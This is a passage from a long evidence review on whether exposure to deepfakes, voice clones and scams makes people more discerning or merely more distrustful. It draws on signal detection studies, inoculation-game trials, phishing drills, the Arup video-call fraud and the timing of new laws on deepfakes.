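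Researchers would also need to track the public as a whole, because people and generators are changing at the same time. Each year, they could test a new sample of people on one fixed set of fakes and on another set from the latest systems. Rising scores on the fixed set would suggest people were learning, and the gap between scores on the two sets would show whether the generators were improving faster.

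If the group with the unlabelled feed recognised AI content better than the group that had seen none, even when the content came from the newest generator, people would be learning from exposure alone, as supporters of gradual release hope. If only the group with feedback improved, release would be a poor substitute for lessons. If nobody could recognise the newest fakes, families and banks would have to rely on passwords and calling back.

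## Whether exposure makes people discerning or distrustful of everything

Signal detection theory gives researchers a way to measure discernment separately from blanket suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, explain it with two overlapping bell curves. Suppose that every item gives a person some impression of how fake it is. Fakes seem more fake than real items on average, but impressions vary, so the two curves overlap. The person sets a cut-off and calls everything above it fake. (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham have people looking for true news instead of fakes, which swaps the labels but works the same way.)

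Psychologists call the distance between the centres of the two curves d′, or "d-prime". It measures discernment. They call the position of the cut-off the bias, or c. A person who lowers the cut-off catches more fakes and raises more false alarms, while d′ stays the same. Both numbers come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

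Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A negative c means the person leans towards answering "fake", and a positive c means they lean towards "real".

The invented listener in the opening section at first caught 50% of cloned calls and doubted 20% of genuine ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84 and a c of 0.42. When the listener became more suspicious, catching 80% of cloned calls but doubting 50% of genuine ones, d′ stayed at 0.84 and only c changed, falling to −0.42. When the listener instead became more discerning, catching 80% of cloned calls and still doubting 20% of genuine ones, d′ doubled to 1.68.

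These formulas assume that the two curves have the same bell shape and width. Researchers can avoid that assumption by asking people to rate items on a scale. They then plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, using each point on the scale as a cut-off. The result is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which bows further from the diagonal when people are better at telling real from fake.

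### A year on r/RealOrAI

Both numbers can also be observed outside a laboratory, in the Reddit community r/RealOrAI, whose members judge whether pictures, videos and sound clips are AI-made. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied about a year of the community's posts, up to April 2026. In some posts, the poster already knows the answer and challenges the others to guess. After 12 hours, a bot scores how strongly the comments lean towards AI and reveals the answer if the poster supplies it.

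Elmas had both a score and an answer for 285 of these posts. Counting any score above one half as a verdict of "AI", the community caught 95 of 119 AI posts, a hit rate of 79.8%. It also wrongly flagged 55 of 166 real posts, a false-alarm rate of 33.1%. That gives:

d′ = 0.836 − (−0.436) = 1.27

c = −½ × (0.836 − 0.436) = −0.20

As a group, the members could tell AI from real posts quite well, but they leaned towards answering "AI". These figures measure the group's combined verdict on posts that people chose as a challenge, so they are weak evidence of how well one person would do on an ordinary day.

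Suspicion grew over the year. The average score rose by about 1.6 points a month on AI posts and 1.3 on real ones, although the rise on real posts was not statistically significant by itself. The odds that the community would wrongly flag a real post rose significantly, by about 16% a month. The community also seemed to catch more of the AI posts, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Elmas writes in the introduction that accuracy declined, but the change was not significant in the paper's own test.

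Members seem to have become more willing to label posts as AI without getting much better at telling them from human posts (a lower cut-off with little change in d′). Exposure may not have caused this shift, because the community was growing quickly and the later members were not all the same people as the earlier ones. The AI posts may also have become harder to recognise during the year, so members could have learned something even though their accuracy stayed steady. Elmas suggests that people came to expect more AI content as more of it appeared.

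The members had little chance to correct themselves, because the bot published a confirmed answer for only 329 of the more than 7,300 posts made after it was introduced. Only 4% of the reasons in comments involved tracing an item to its source, the method most likely to settle the matter. About 70% concerned what people could see or hear, such as odd hands or lighting.

### One obvious deepfake

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested whether seeing one deepfake makes people more suspicious of what they see next. They gave 200 people ten political speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, some real and some fake, as text, audio or video. They didn't mention fakes, and asked only what came to mind. Everyone also watched one crude deepfake in which a man's face and glasses change shape, with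 half the participants randomly assigned to see it before the speeches and half afterwards.

Seeing the deepfake first made people more suspicious, but it didn't clearly make them better at telling real speeches from fake ones. They were 6.3 percentage points more likely to voice suspicion about a real speech and 7.4 points more likely to voice it about a fake one, but only the increase for real speeches was statistically significant. That increase was large, given that participants overall voiced suspicion about just 6% of real videos with sound.

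This is the best evidence that exposure by itself can make people distrustful, but it covers only one clip and the few minutes after it. The clip was also an unusually obvious deepfake. People noticed something wrong in 86.5% of responses, whereas a deepfake that nobody notices gives people no reason to become suspicious.

### The dispute over inoculation games

Psychological inoculation should work better than exposure alone, because it explains how a trick works as well as showing it. Researchers have tested it extensively with *Bad News*, an online game in which players create and spread misinformation and learn six common techniques, such as polarising an audience. *Good News about Bad News* reports that playing the game lowered people's trust in false posts by 0.60 standard deviations compared with a control group, while the first study of the game found 0.52. Psychologists call this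 measure d, which is different from d′, and consider effects of this size medium to large.

But people who had become more suspicious of everything would also trust false posts less. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using ROC curves. Where the true and false items were comparable, players rated all the news as less true, and neither game improved discernment. *Mixed news about the Bad News Game* describes four replications that added more true tweets. After the game, belief in true tweets fell as much or almost as much as belief in false ones.

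Supporters of the games answered with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Sander van der Linden co-wrote both this analysis and the first study of *Bad News*. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the result a direct rebuttal of the earlier criticism.

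The critics were not persuaded. Two months later, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated a trial in which Indian players had become better at telling true headlines from false ones, but found no evidence of improvement.

The pooled analysis deserves more weight than any single trial, because a trial with a few hundred people can easily miss a small gain in discernment. But pooling can't correct for poorly chosen test items. If the true headlines in an experiment are all unemotional, a player who has learned to distrust emotional language will look discerning, but will also distrust true news about a disaster. Inoculation probably improves discernment somewhat, but the case is weaker for *Bad News* than for inoculation in general.

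These results do not necessarily apply to deepfakes. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* explains that researchers chose the test posts mainly for their use of a manipulative technique, whether or not every claim in them was false. Training to spot such techniques might help a mother notice that a caller is frightening her into paying, but it doesn't teach her how to tell whether the voice is her daughter's.

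Most people hear about fakes from news reports, fact-checks and lists of tips, not from inoculation games. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested all three on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most versions made people less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers' new versions, designed to avoid this side effect, did no better.

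News reports are one of the main ways people learn from others' bad experiences with AI, so this is a problem for the idea that exposure teaches a whole society. The damage may not last, though. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, both the extra doubt about true claims and the benefit had disappeared.

### How quickly protection fades

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 people to measure how long inoculation lasts. In one, people read a message that prepared them for a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause climate change. They then saw the petition immediately, about a week later or about a month later. Some read the message again after about a week, as a booster. In another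 experiment, people played *Bad News*, and the booster was a new version of the game.

The table shows how much better protected people were than a control group, in standard deviations.

| | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |

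The written message lost almost half its effect within about a week, and the game lost more than two-thirds. The written booster appeared to help, though people who read the message twice were not significantly better protected than those who read it once. Short videos remained effective for a month. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* cites an earlier study in which the effects of *Bad News* lasted up to 13 weeks, but those players had regular reminders.

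People's memory of the lesson predicted their resistance better than their motivation to defend themselves did. The written booster improved their memory but had no detectable effect on their motivation. Seeing another fake can't refresh an explanation that people never received, which weakens the argument that each new AI system in a gradual release would act as a booster. The fading is also a problem for the case for delay, since a single public warning would lose most of its effect long before a system held back for years came out.

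### Lessons aimed at deepfakes

Trials of lessons about deepfakes are much rarer. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned American adults to one of five short lessons or no lesson, then asked them to judge 15 images. They analysed results from 1,112 people. The d′ and c values in the table come from the group averages, so they are approximate.

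| Lesson | Fakes caught | Real images called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 16% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Written tips | 69% | 17% | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Written tips with example pictures | 74% | 20% | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Game of finding errors in fakes | 66% | 19% | 1.30 | 0.24 |
| Ten practice images with feedback | 60% | 16% | 1.26 | 0.38 |
| Explanation of how image generators work | 64% | 16% | 1.37 | 0.31 |

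Only the two sets of tips significantly increased the number of fakes people caught. People whose tips included pictures caught 74% of the fakes, compared with 69% for people whose tips had none. But d′, which measures how well people tell fake from real, barely differed between the two groups, so most of the difference came from a greater readiness to call things fake.

Geissler and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the lessons preserved trust in real images. The group that saw example pictures was four points less accurate on real images than the group with no lesson, and the uncertainty around that figure allows for a loss of about nine points. The researchers also cite earlier trials in which tips about deepfake images made people worse at recognising real ones.

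Feedback made no difference in Geissler's study, but it clearly helped Milička's Czech readers, who had more practice and saw labelled pairs. Geissler's participants judged ten single images of very different kinds and found out only whether each answer was right, which may have been too little to learn from.

Two weeks later, none of the lessons had a significant effect. People who had seen the tips with pictures still caught 68% of the fakes, compared with 64% for those who had no lesson, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Some participants had also dropped out, which made a small lasting effect harder to detect.

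### When people know that a video is fake

Even people who could always spot a fake would not be fully protected, because a video can influence them after they have accepted that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people what looked like secret footage of a local official admitting he had taken a bribe. In their second experiment, some people watched a real recording of an actor and others watched a deepfake version. Some were warned only that deepfakes exist, and others were warned that this particular video was one.

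The table gives the percentage of viewers who judged the official guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake video | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Real video | 90% | 82% | 66% |

When background noise hid the confession, only 10% of viewers judged the official guilty based on the video. A specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who said they believed the warning still relied on the video to conclude that the official was guilty.

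Each group in the second experiment had only 34 to 48 people, and the case was fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have treated the video as part of a story they were supposed to accept. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 1,250 British adults and a different story, in which a deepfake witness accuses a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning again reduced the video's effect without eliminating it. This case was also fictional, so participants may have accepted the video for the same reason.

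The general warning made viewers less willing to rely on the video, even when it was real, without making them more likely to say it was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings. That is difficult for public awareness campaigns before a new system comes out, because a government cannot warn people about specific fakes that nobody has made yet. Advice to call a relative back avoids this problem.

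### The liar's dividend

General distrust helps people who have something to hide, because they can dismiss a true recording as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine. In those posts, the most common kind of misinformation about deepfakes was the claim that real footage was fake.

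In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then saw invented responses from the politicians involved. When the evidence was a written report, the false claim won a politician more support than staying silent or apologising, but it was largely ineffective against video.

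Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that people can also come to doubt real video, depending on who calls it fake. When a warning that seemed to come from a social media platform falsely called the real confession a deepfake, the share of viewers who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. People expect a politician to deny a scandal, but they have less reason to expect a platform to lie about it.

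In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him and two other men was AI-made, though it was authentic. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement and found that 91% distrusted it and 2% believed it. The most common reason for distrust was that AI could not have produced such a recording, with its overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. A similar denial might succeed later if people come to think AI can produce such recordings.

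This defence depended on the limits of AI in 2023. As people learn that AI can imitate those details, they will lose their best reason for rejecting a denial like Ardol's. Exposure to better systems could therefore increase the liar's dividend even if everyone's beliefs about AI are accurate.

Mohamed also examined reactions to a real case, an AI-made recording from March 2024 in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appears to discuss attacks on civilians. Of 106 popular comments, 82% expressed distrust and 9% trusted the post. But only about a tenth of the reasons for distrust concerned AI. Commenters more often attacked the man who had posted the recording, and some accepted it as genuine while defending what the general appeared to say. Those who correctly distrusted it did so largely because of their politics, which would not help them recognise a fake that favoured their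 own side. Popular comments are a poor sample of public opinion, so the percentages are less informative than the reasons commenters gave.

### When suspicion is worth having

Blanket suspicion can still protect people, depending on how common fakes are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Two hypothetical people are as discerning as the r/RealOrAI crowd, with a d′ of 1.27. The suspicious one shares the crowd's bias, so she catches 80% of fakes and doubts 33% of real items. The trusting one leans equally far the other way, so he catches 67% of fakes and doubts 20% of real items. Each receives 1,000 urgent calls that seem to come from relatives (an invented number).

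| | 10 of 1,000 calls are fake | 500 of 1,000 calls are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fakes the suspicious person catches | 1.3 | 65 |
| Extra real calls she doubts | 129 | 65 |

Suppose each fake call a person believes costs $5,400, the amount Del Mastro's family lost. If only 10 calls are fake, the extra suspicion saves about $7,000, so it is worthwhile as long as each of the 129 extra false alarms costs less than about $55. If half the calls are fake, that limit rises to $5,400.

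Calling back costs much less than $55, so suspicion can be a good policy even when fakes are rare, provided people do call back. A person with greater discernment (a higher d′) can catch more fakes without doubting more real calls.

Suspicion is usually less worthwhile for news and political recordings. Most people can't phone a politician to check whether a recording is real, and others suffer more than the person who wrongly doubts it. For example, a voter who dismisses a genuine recording of corruption helps the politician at the public's expense.

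Distrust can also harm ordinary writers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the author of using AI. Some reviewers had good evidence, for example that the author did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing, an accusation that an honest author can't easily disprove.

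Suspicion is more useful when people adjust it to the number of fakes around them, but they don't seem to do this without help. In another experiment by Groh and colleagues, 1,006 people judged 20 political speeches, of which either 4 or 16 were fake. Nobody told them the proportion or whether their answers were right. Those given 16 fakes were about 6 points worse at recognising a fake than those given 4, and about 7 points better at recognising a real speech. They may have expected a more even mix and hesitated to call so many speeches fake. Fakes could therefore become much more common without making the public more careful, if people don't find out which items were fake.

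## Whether defences against fraud improve with experience of fraud

Fraud victims are more likely than most people to discover their mistakes, because they lose money. Fraud attempts are also frequent, and police record the losses. If experience of deception makes people harder to deceive, the effect should be easiest to find in fraud. Most of the evidence comes from scams that did not need AI.

### Hearing about a scam first

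For *Exposed to Scams* (2019), DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, which collects consumer complaints. Among people who had already heard of the scam when it reached them, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of the others. News stories were by far the most common way they had learned about fraud, and over 40% had also heard about it by word of mouth. This supports the idea that reading about other people's losses can help protect people from fraud.

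The gap probably overstates the protection. Of the people who reported fake online sellers, 47% lost money, compared with 3% of those who reported bogus tax collectors. If the tax scam was also better known, some of the gap comes from the type of scam rather than from knowing about it. People who hung up may also remember having known more than they did. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* avoids this memory problem because its researchers posed as an invented government agency and watched what older people did. It reports that 16.4% engaged without scepticism and that awareness of scams was one of the factors associated with vulnerability, though this is still a correlation.

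Frequent contact with scammers doesn't seem to protect people by itself. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022), a survey for AARP, an American organisation for older people, found that people who had lost money reported 58% more encounters with fraud than people who had not. Someone who gets more scam calls has more chances to lose money, so this doesn't mean that encounters make people gullible. But if each encounter taught people much, victims should not report more encounters than non-victims.

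### Victims who pay again

Many victims of postal scams respond again, even though losing money ought to teach them more than hearing about somebody else's loss. *Using Scammers' Data* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of four businesses that ran postal scams over nearly 20 years. It found that 62% of victims responded to more than one mailing. The 8.8% who responded more than 20 times lost $1,771 on average.

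Many of these people may never have realised that they were victims. A typical postal scam promises a prize in return for a fee, and someone who pays and hears nothing can go on hoping. Scammers also seek out people who have paid before. ASIS International reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints in 2025 about "recovery scams", in which fraudsters offer to get back money the victim lost to an earlier fraud. Some posed as staff of the FBI's complaint centre. A loss also does not remove the reasons a person was receptive to the scam. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* lists loneliness and financial insecurity among these reasons.

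The United States Postal Inspection Service gave researchers an unusual chance to test whether an explanation would help. When inspectors identify an address that scammers use, they intercept the payments and eventually return them to the senders. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) reports that the envelope comes back with a yellow return-to-sender sticker and no reason, so victims get their money back without being told they were defrauded.

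*A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 2,253 fraud victims. One group received a letter telling them that they had paid a scammer and explaining how to spot the next one. Another received the letter and five further mailings, two weeks apart. For four months, inspectors watched for new payments from the same addresses. The single letter cut the rate of repeat payment by 8.6%, and the full series cut it by 22.4%.

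Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Calling all fraud fighters!* that the campaign cut the share of victims who paid again by five percentage points. The reported figures imply that about 22 in 100 victims paid again if they received no explanation, and about 17 in 100 still did after the full series of six mailings. The trial is some of the best evidence available on fraud education because it measured real payments by real victims, but it counted only payments that inspectors intercepted.

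### A lesson and a reminder

Education can make people more discerning about fraud, at least for a while. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to a three-minute video about investment fraud, a text version, or no lesson. The lesson covered five sales techniques, such as promising huge returns and creating urgency. Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in fraudulent and legitimate offers, from 1 to 10. Three months later, half of those who had a lesson got the other version as a reminder, and all remaining participants rated offers again at six months.

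| Average willingness to invest | No lesson | One lesson | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers, straight after the lesson | 5.4 | 3.0–3.2 | |
| Legitimate offer, straight after the lesson | 5.1 | 4.5–4.8 | |
| Fraudulent offers, six months later | 5.8 | 5.6–5.7 | 5.2 |
| Legitimate offers, six months later | 4.8 | 4.5–4.8 | 4.6 |

At first the lesson put people off fraud far more than it put them off investing. Six months later the lesson alone had no detectable effect, and adding a reminder preserved only about a quarter of the original benefit. Even people who got the reminder preferred the fraudulent offers to the legitimate ones. Almost all the reminder's effect was among people with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy. Among the third of participants with the lowest cognitive ability, those who had only read the text were less worried about losing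 money in the frauds than those who had no lesson.

Other training has mainly made people more cautious. In *Spot the Scam* (2026), younger and older adults judged real and fraudulent emails before and after training. They became more likely to call an email a scam but no better at telling real emails from fraudulent ones. That extra caution may be reasonable for email, because checking a doubtful message takes little effort.

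### Phishing drills

Phishing drills resemble a vaccine against fraud. During ordinary work, a company sends its staff a harmless imitation of a fraudulent email, and anyone who clicks on it immediately sees a page that explains the trick. Small doses of exposure with feedback should be most likely to protect people under these conditions.

Two large randomised trials found otherwise. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a trial at a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports one at UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. In both trials, a control group received the same kinds of fake email but saw no lesson after clicking.

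| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Duration | 15 months | 8 months |
| Fake emails per person | 8 | 8, one a month |
| Clicked at least once | 32% | 56% |
| Effect of the lesson | Clicks rose from about 5.2% of emails to 6.1% | Clicks fell by 1.7 percentage points |

The benefit at UC San Diego was small partly because few people received the lesson. Only about one employee in ten clicked on a typical fake email, so the other nine were not shown the lesson, and hundreds of people who had avoided seven fakes fell for the eighth. Even when people did click, over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. The hospital's compulsory annual course did no better, since employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

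Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later simulated phishing email than those who were given the lesson but did not finish it. Ho and colleagues think the lesson explains part of this difference, because employees who finished a plain web page showed no such benefit. But employees chose whether to finish, and careful employees may have been more likely to do so.

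The lesson did harm in Lain's trial, possibly because it reassured people. In a questionnaire, 43% of respondents who remembered the training page said that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative, but it is the clearest hint in the fraud research that a harmless encounter can make people less vigilant.

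A later study by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), concludes that drills work by reminding people of the threat, since employees rarely read the training material. It describes phishing as a problem of attention rather than knowledge. This helps to reconcile the findings on drills with the finding that Czech readers learned to recognise AI text from feedback. Those readers were there to judge passages, whereas employees come across phishing emails while trying to clear their inboxes.

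Neither trial had a group that received no fake emails, so they measured the effect of the explanation and not of the drill itself. Staff who had never received a fake email might have done worse than either group. But more than half of one workforce clicked within eight months, which gives little support to the idea that people learn from exposure.

Two kinds of warning in Lain's trial worked much better than the lesson. The company put a short warning above some of the fake emails, saying that the message looked suspicious. Employees who saw no warning did something dangerous, such as entering a password, 2,994 times, compared with 998 times in the equally large group that saw the short warning. A more detailed warning was not significantly more effective. The trial somewhat overstates the benefit of warnings, because they appeared only on fake emails, and a real filter would also put them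 on some genuine ones.

The company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious messages. About 10% of the reports of a fake phishing email arrived within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report it, probably one of them within five minutes. Reporting did not decline over the 15 months, and in the last five months the reports would have exposed 252 real campaigns. The experience of a few alert employees could protect everyone else here, if the company blocked the email once they reported it. Ariana Mirian, who worked on the UC San Diego trial, similarly argues in Marketplace's *Why cybersecurity training isn’t enough to stop phishing hacks* (2025) for systems that compensate for human error.

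### Why the loss figures settle little

At UC San Diego, a fake email about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in holiday policy fooled 30.8%. If a hospital sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June, far fewer people would be fooled the second time, even if the staff had learned nothing. National fraud statistics have the same weakness, because nobody holds the attacks constant.

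Losses are rising. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in online crime losses to the FBI in 2025, including more than $17.7 billion from fraud, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Complaints of all kinds rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597, and losses among people over 60 rose 37% to about $7.7 billion.

The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time and recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These were about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, so cloned voices in family emergencies can account for only a small part. The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low. Victims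 have to notice AI to report it, and they are less likely to notice a more convincing clone.

The Consumer Federation of America's estimate is much larger. It put the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, up 25.8% on the year before, with $6.3 billion from fraud that used AI. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the estimate builds on the FBI's data. Both dollar amounts are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate seems to be the FBI's figure scaled up for under-reporting, rather than separate evidence of how common AI fraud is.

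None of this shows that people aren't adapting. Total reported losses depend on how many attempts criminals make, how many succeed, how much each one takes and how many victims report it. In an invented example, AI lets scammers double their calls from one million to two million, while the share of people who pay falls from 1% to 0.7%. Each call is 30% less likely to succeed, but the number of victims rises from 10,000 to 14,000. Learning can also push the official figures up, if publicity helps more victims realise they should report the crime.

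Falling losses would be just as hard to interpret. Scammers who find bank customers too well protected can switch to cryptocurrency, to older people or to another country. The bank customers' losses will then fall because the scammers have moved on, while losses elsewhere rise. The 37% rise among the over-60s, well above the overall growth, is consistent with such a shift, but it could also mean only that older people have more savings to take.

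Total fraud losses don't isolate adaptation, because they also change as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. A better measure would be the success rate of one standard scam attempt, repeated each year on a new random sample of people. A second attempt, using the latest voice cloning, could be run alongside it. Employers already run phishing drills, which would come close to this for email if they reused some of the same fake messages each year.

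### The Arup video call

The fraud against Arup in January 2024 is a good test of what would have helped, because the employee was initially suspicious of a message proposing a secret transaction. China Daily (2024) reports that his doubts waned once he saw the apparent chief financial officer on video. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, according to South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

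The forgery was cruder than one might expect from the size of the loss. The Hong Kong government says that the fraudsters pre-recorded the meeting, using video and speech of the executive that they found online, and did not interact with the employee during it. They gave their instructions, ended the call and sent further payment details by instant message. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

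The employee's suspicion and the check with head office both worked, but in between he treated the video meeting as confirmation of the message, although the same people had arranged both. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, stresses in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that nobody had broken into the company's systems, and he calls the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering". The employee could not have learned much from earlier victims, since police said it was the first fraud of this kind they had seen in the city.

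If a rule had required him to ring the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory before the first transfer, the call would almost certainly have exposed the fraud. Other rules would have been less reliable, and the success of some would have depended on how good the fake was.

| Defence | Against the recording used at Arup | Against a fake that can talk back |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for flaws in the video | Failed | Weaker still as fakes improve |
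| Asking something only the real person knows | Would probably have worked | Works if the answer is secret |
| Calling back on a known number | Would probably have worked | Works unless the criminals also control that line |
| Requiring a second person's approval | Works if that person checks independently | The same |
| Holding the payment for a day or more | Works if somebody uses the time to check | The same |

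Hong Kong police recommended the second of these defences after the case. In The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, an officer advises people to ask questions that test a participant's identity, and warns that scammers discourage this by claiming to be in a hurry. A recording could not have answered such questions, but a live deepfake could, so they have to be about something that isn't online or in stolen emails. A family code word is the same defence with the answer agreed beforehand, and it fails if someone forgets the word or accidentally reveals it.

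Delaying a payment helps only if someone checks the request in the meantime. Arup's payments went out over a week, which was long enough for someone to phone and verify the request, but nobody did. An overnight hold on cash transfers would probably have protected Del Mastro, because she rang her daughter later the same day and could have cancelled both payments. Such a hold would also have delayed money for families in real emergencies.

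Outsiders who handle the payment can also help, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 51% of people who said that a bank, shop or other organisation had tried to intervene avoided losing money, compared with about 57% of everyone who had engaged with a scammer. The 51% therefore doesn't prove that intervening prevented any losses. But the comparison may understate the effect of intervening, because tellers and cashiers usually step in when the customer is about to pay, and so see the harder cases.

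### What a better fake changes

Verification procedures can themselves be unsafe. Some banks have let customers prove who they are by speaking, and checked the voice against a stored voiceprint. This needs no skill from the customer, but it relies entirely on the voice, which AI can clone. Altman criticised banks in July 2025 for still accepting this check. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) likewise argues that recognising a familiar face on video or trusting a voice is no longer reliable authentication.

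Some skills, however, do not depend on the quality of the fake. Burke's participants learned to notice urgency, claims of authority and promises of riches, and a scammer with a perfect voice clone still has to frighten or tempt somebody into paying. But this skill fades within months, and people have to use it when they are frightened or busy. A rule that employees must call back before every payment to a new account does not depend on their noticing warning signs.

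Procedures therefore probably protect people more than skill at spotting fraud does. Call-backs should keep working as fakes improve, because the decision no longer depends on a face or voice. The trials tested lessons and email warnings, not call-backs, so the case for call-backs rests on how they work and on individual frauds like the one against Arup. Email warnings will work less well if criminals use AI to write messages that filters no longer flag.

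Experience matters most in getting people to adopt a rule such as requiring call-backs, and to keep to it. A finance department can adopt the rule without having encountered a deepfake, but employees have to follow it even when someone who looks like the chief financial officer says the deal is secret and urgent. An employee who has heard about the deepfake fraud at Arup has a better reason to insist on calling back.

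## Whether institutions change their rules in response to small harms

A finance department that has heard about the Arup fraud can adopt a call-back rule in an afternoon, but courts, legislatures and universities take much longer to change their rules. Supporters of gradual release expect small early harms to prompt these institutions to act while AI is still fairly weak, whereas Soares doubted that even a pandemic would prompt governments to act. New rules should appear soon after the first harms if small harms drive them, and before the first harms if institutions plan ahead.

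| Rule | First public warning | First widely reported harm | Rule adopted | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts: US federal rule on deepfaked evidence | By 2023 | September 2025 | Not adopted | Not in force |
| Courts: Louisiana duty to verify evidence | By 2023 | September 2025 | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Intimate images: US Take It Down Act | December 2017 | December 2017 | May 2025 | May 2025 for offenders, May 2026 for platforms |
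| Education: University of Sydney assessment policy | December 2022 | December 2022 | November 2024 | 2025 |
| Elections: Texas deepfake law | 2018 | January 2024 | June 2019 | September 2019 |
| Elections: US ban on AI voices in robocalls | 2018 | January 2024 | February 2024 | February 2024 |

The first two columns involve some judgment, since someone has usually worried about a problem before the press notices it. The election harm listed is the first prominent American case, but Slovakia had a case a few months earlier.

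The amount of harm does not explain which rules changed first. Texas passed its deepfake law more than four years before a deepfake caused trouble in an American election, while Congress took over seven years to act on deepfake pornography, which hurt people from the start. The quickest response to an actual harm came from a regulator that could apply an existing law.

### Courts waiting for cases

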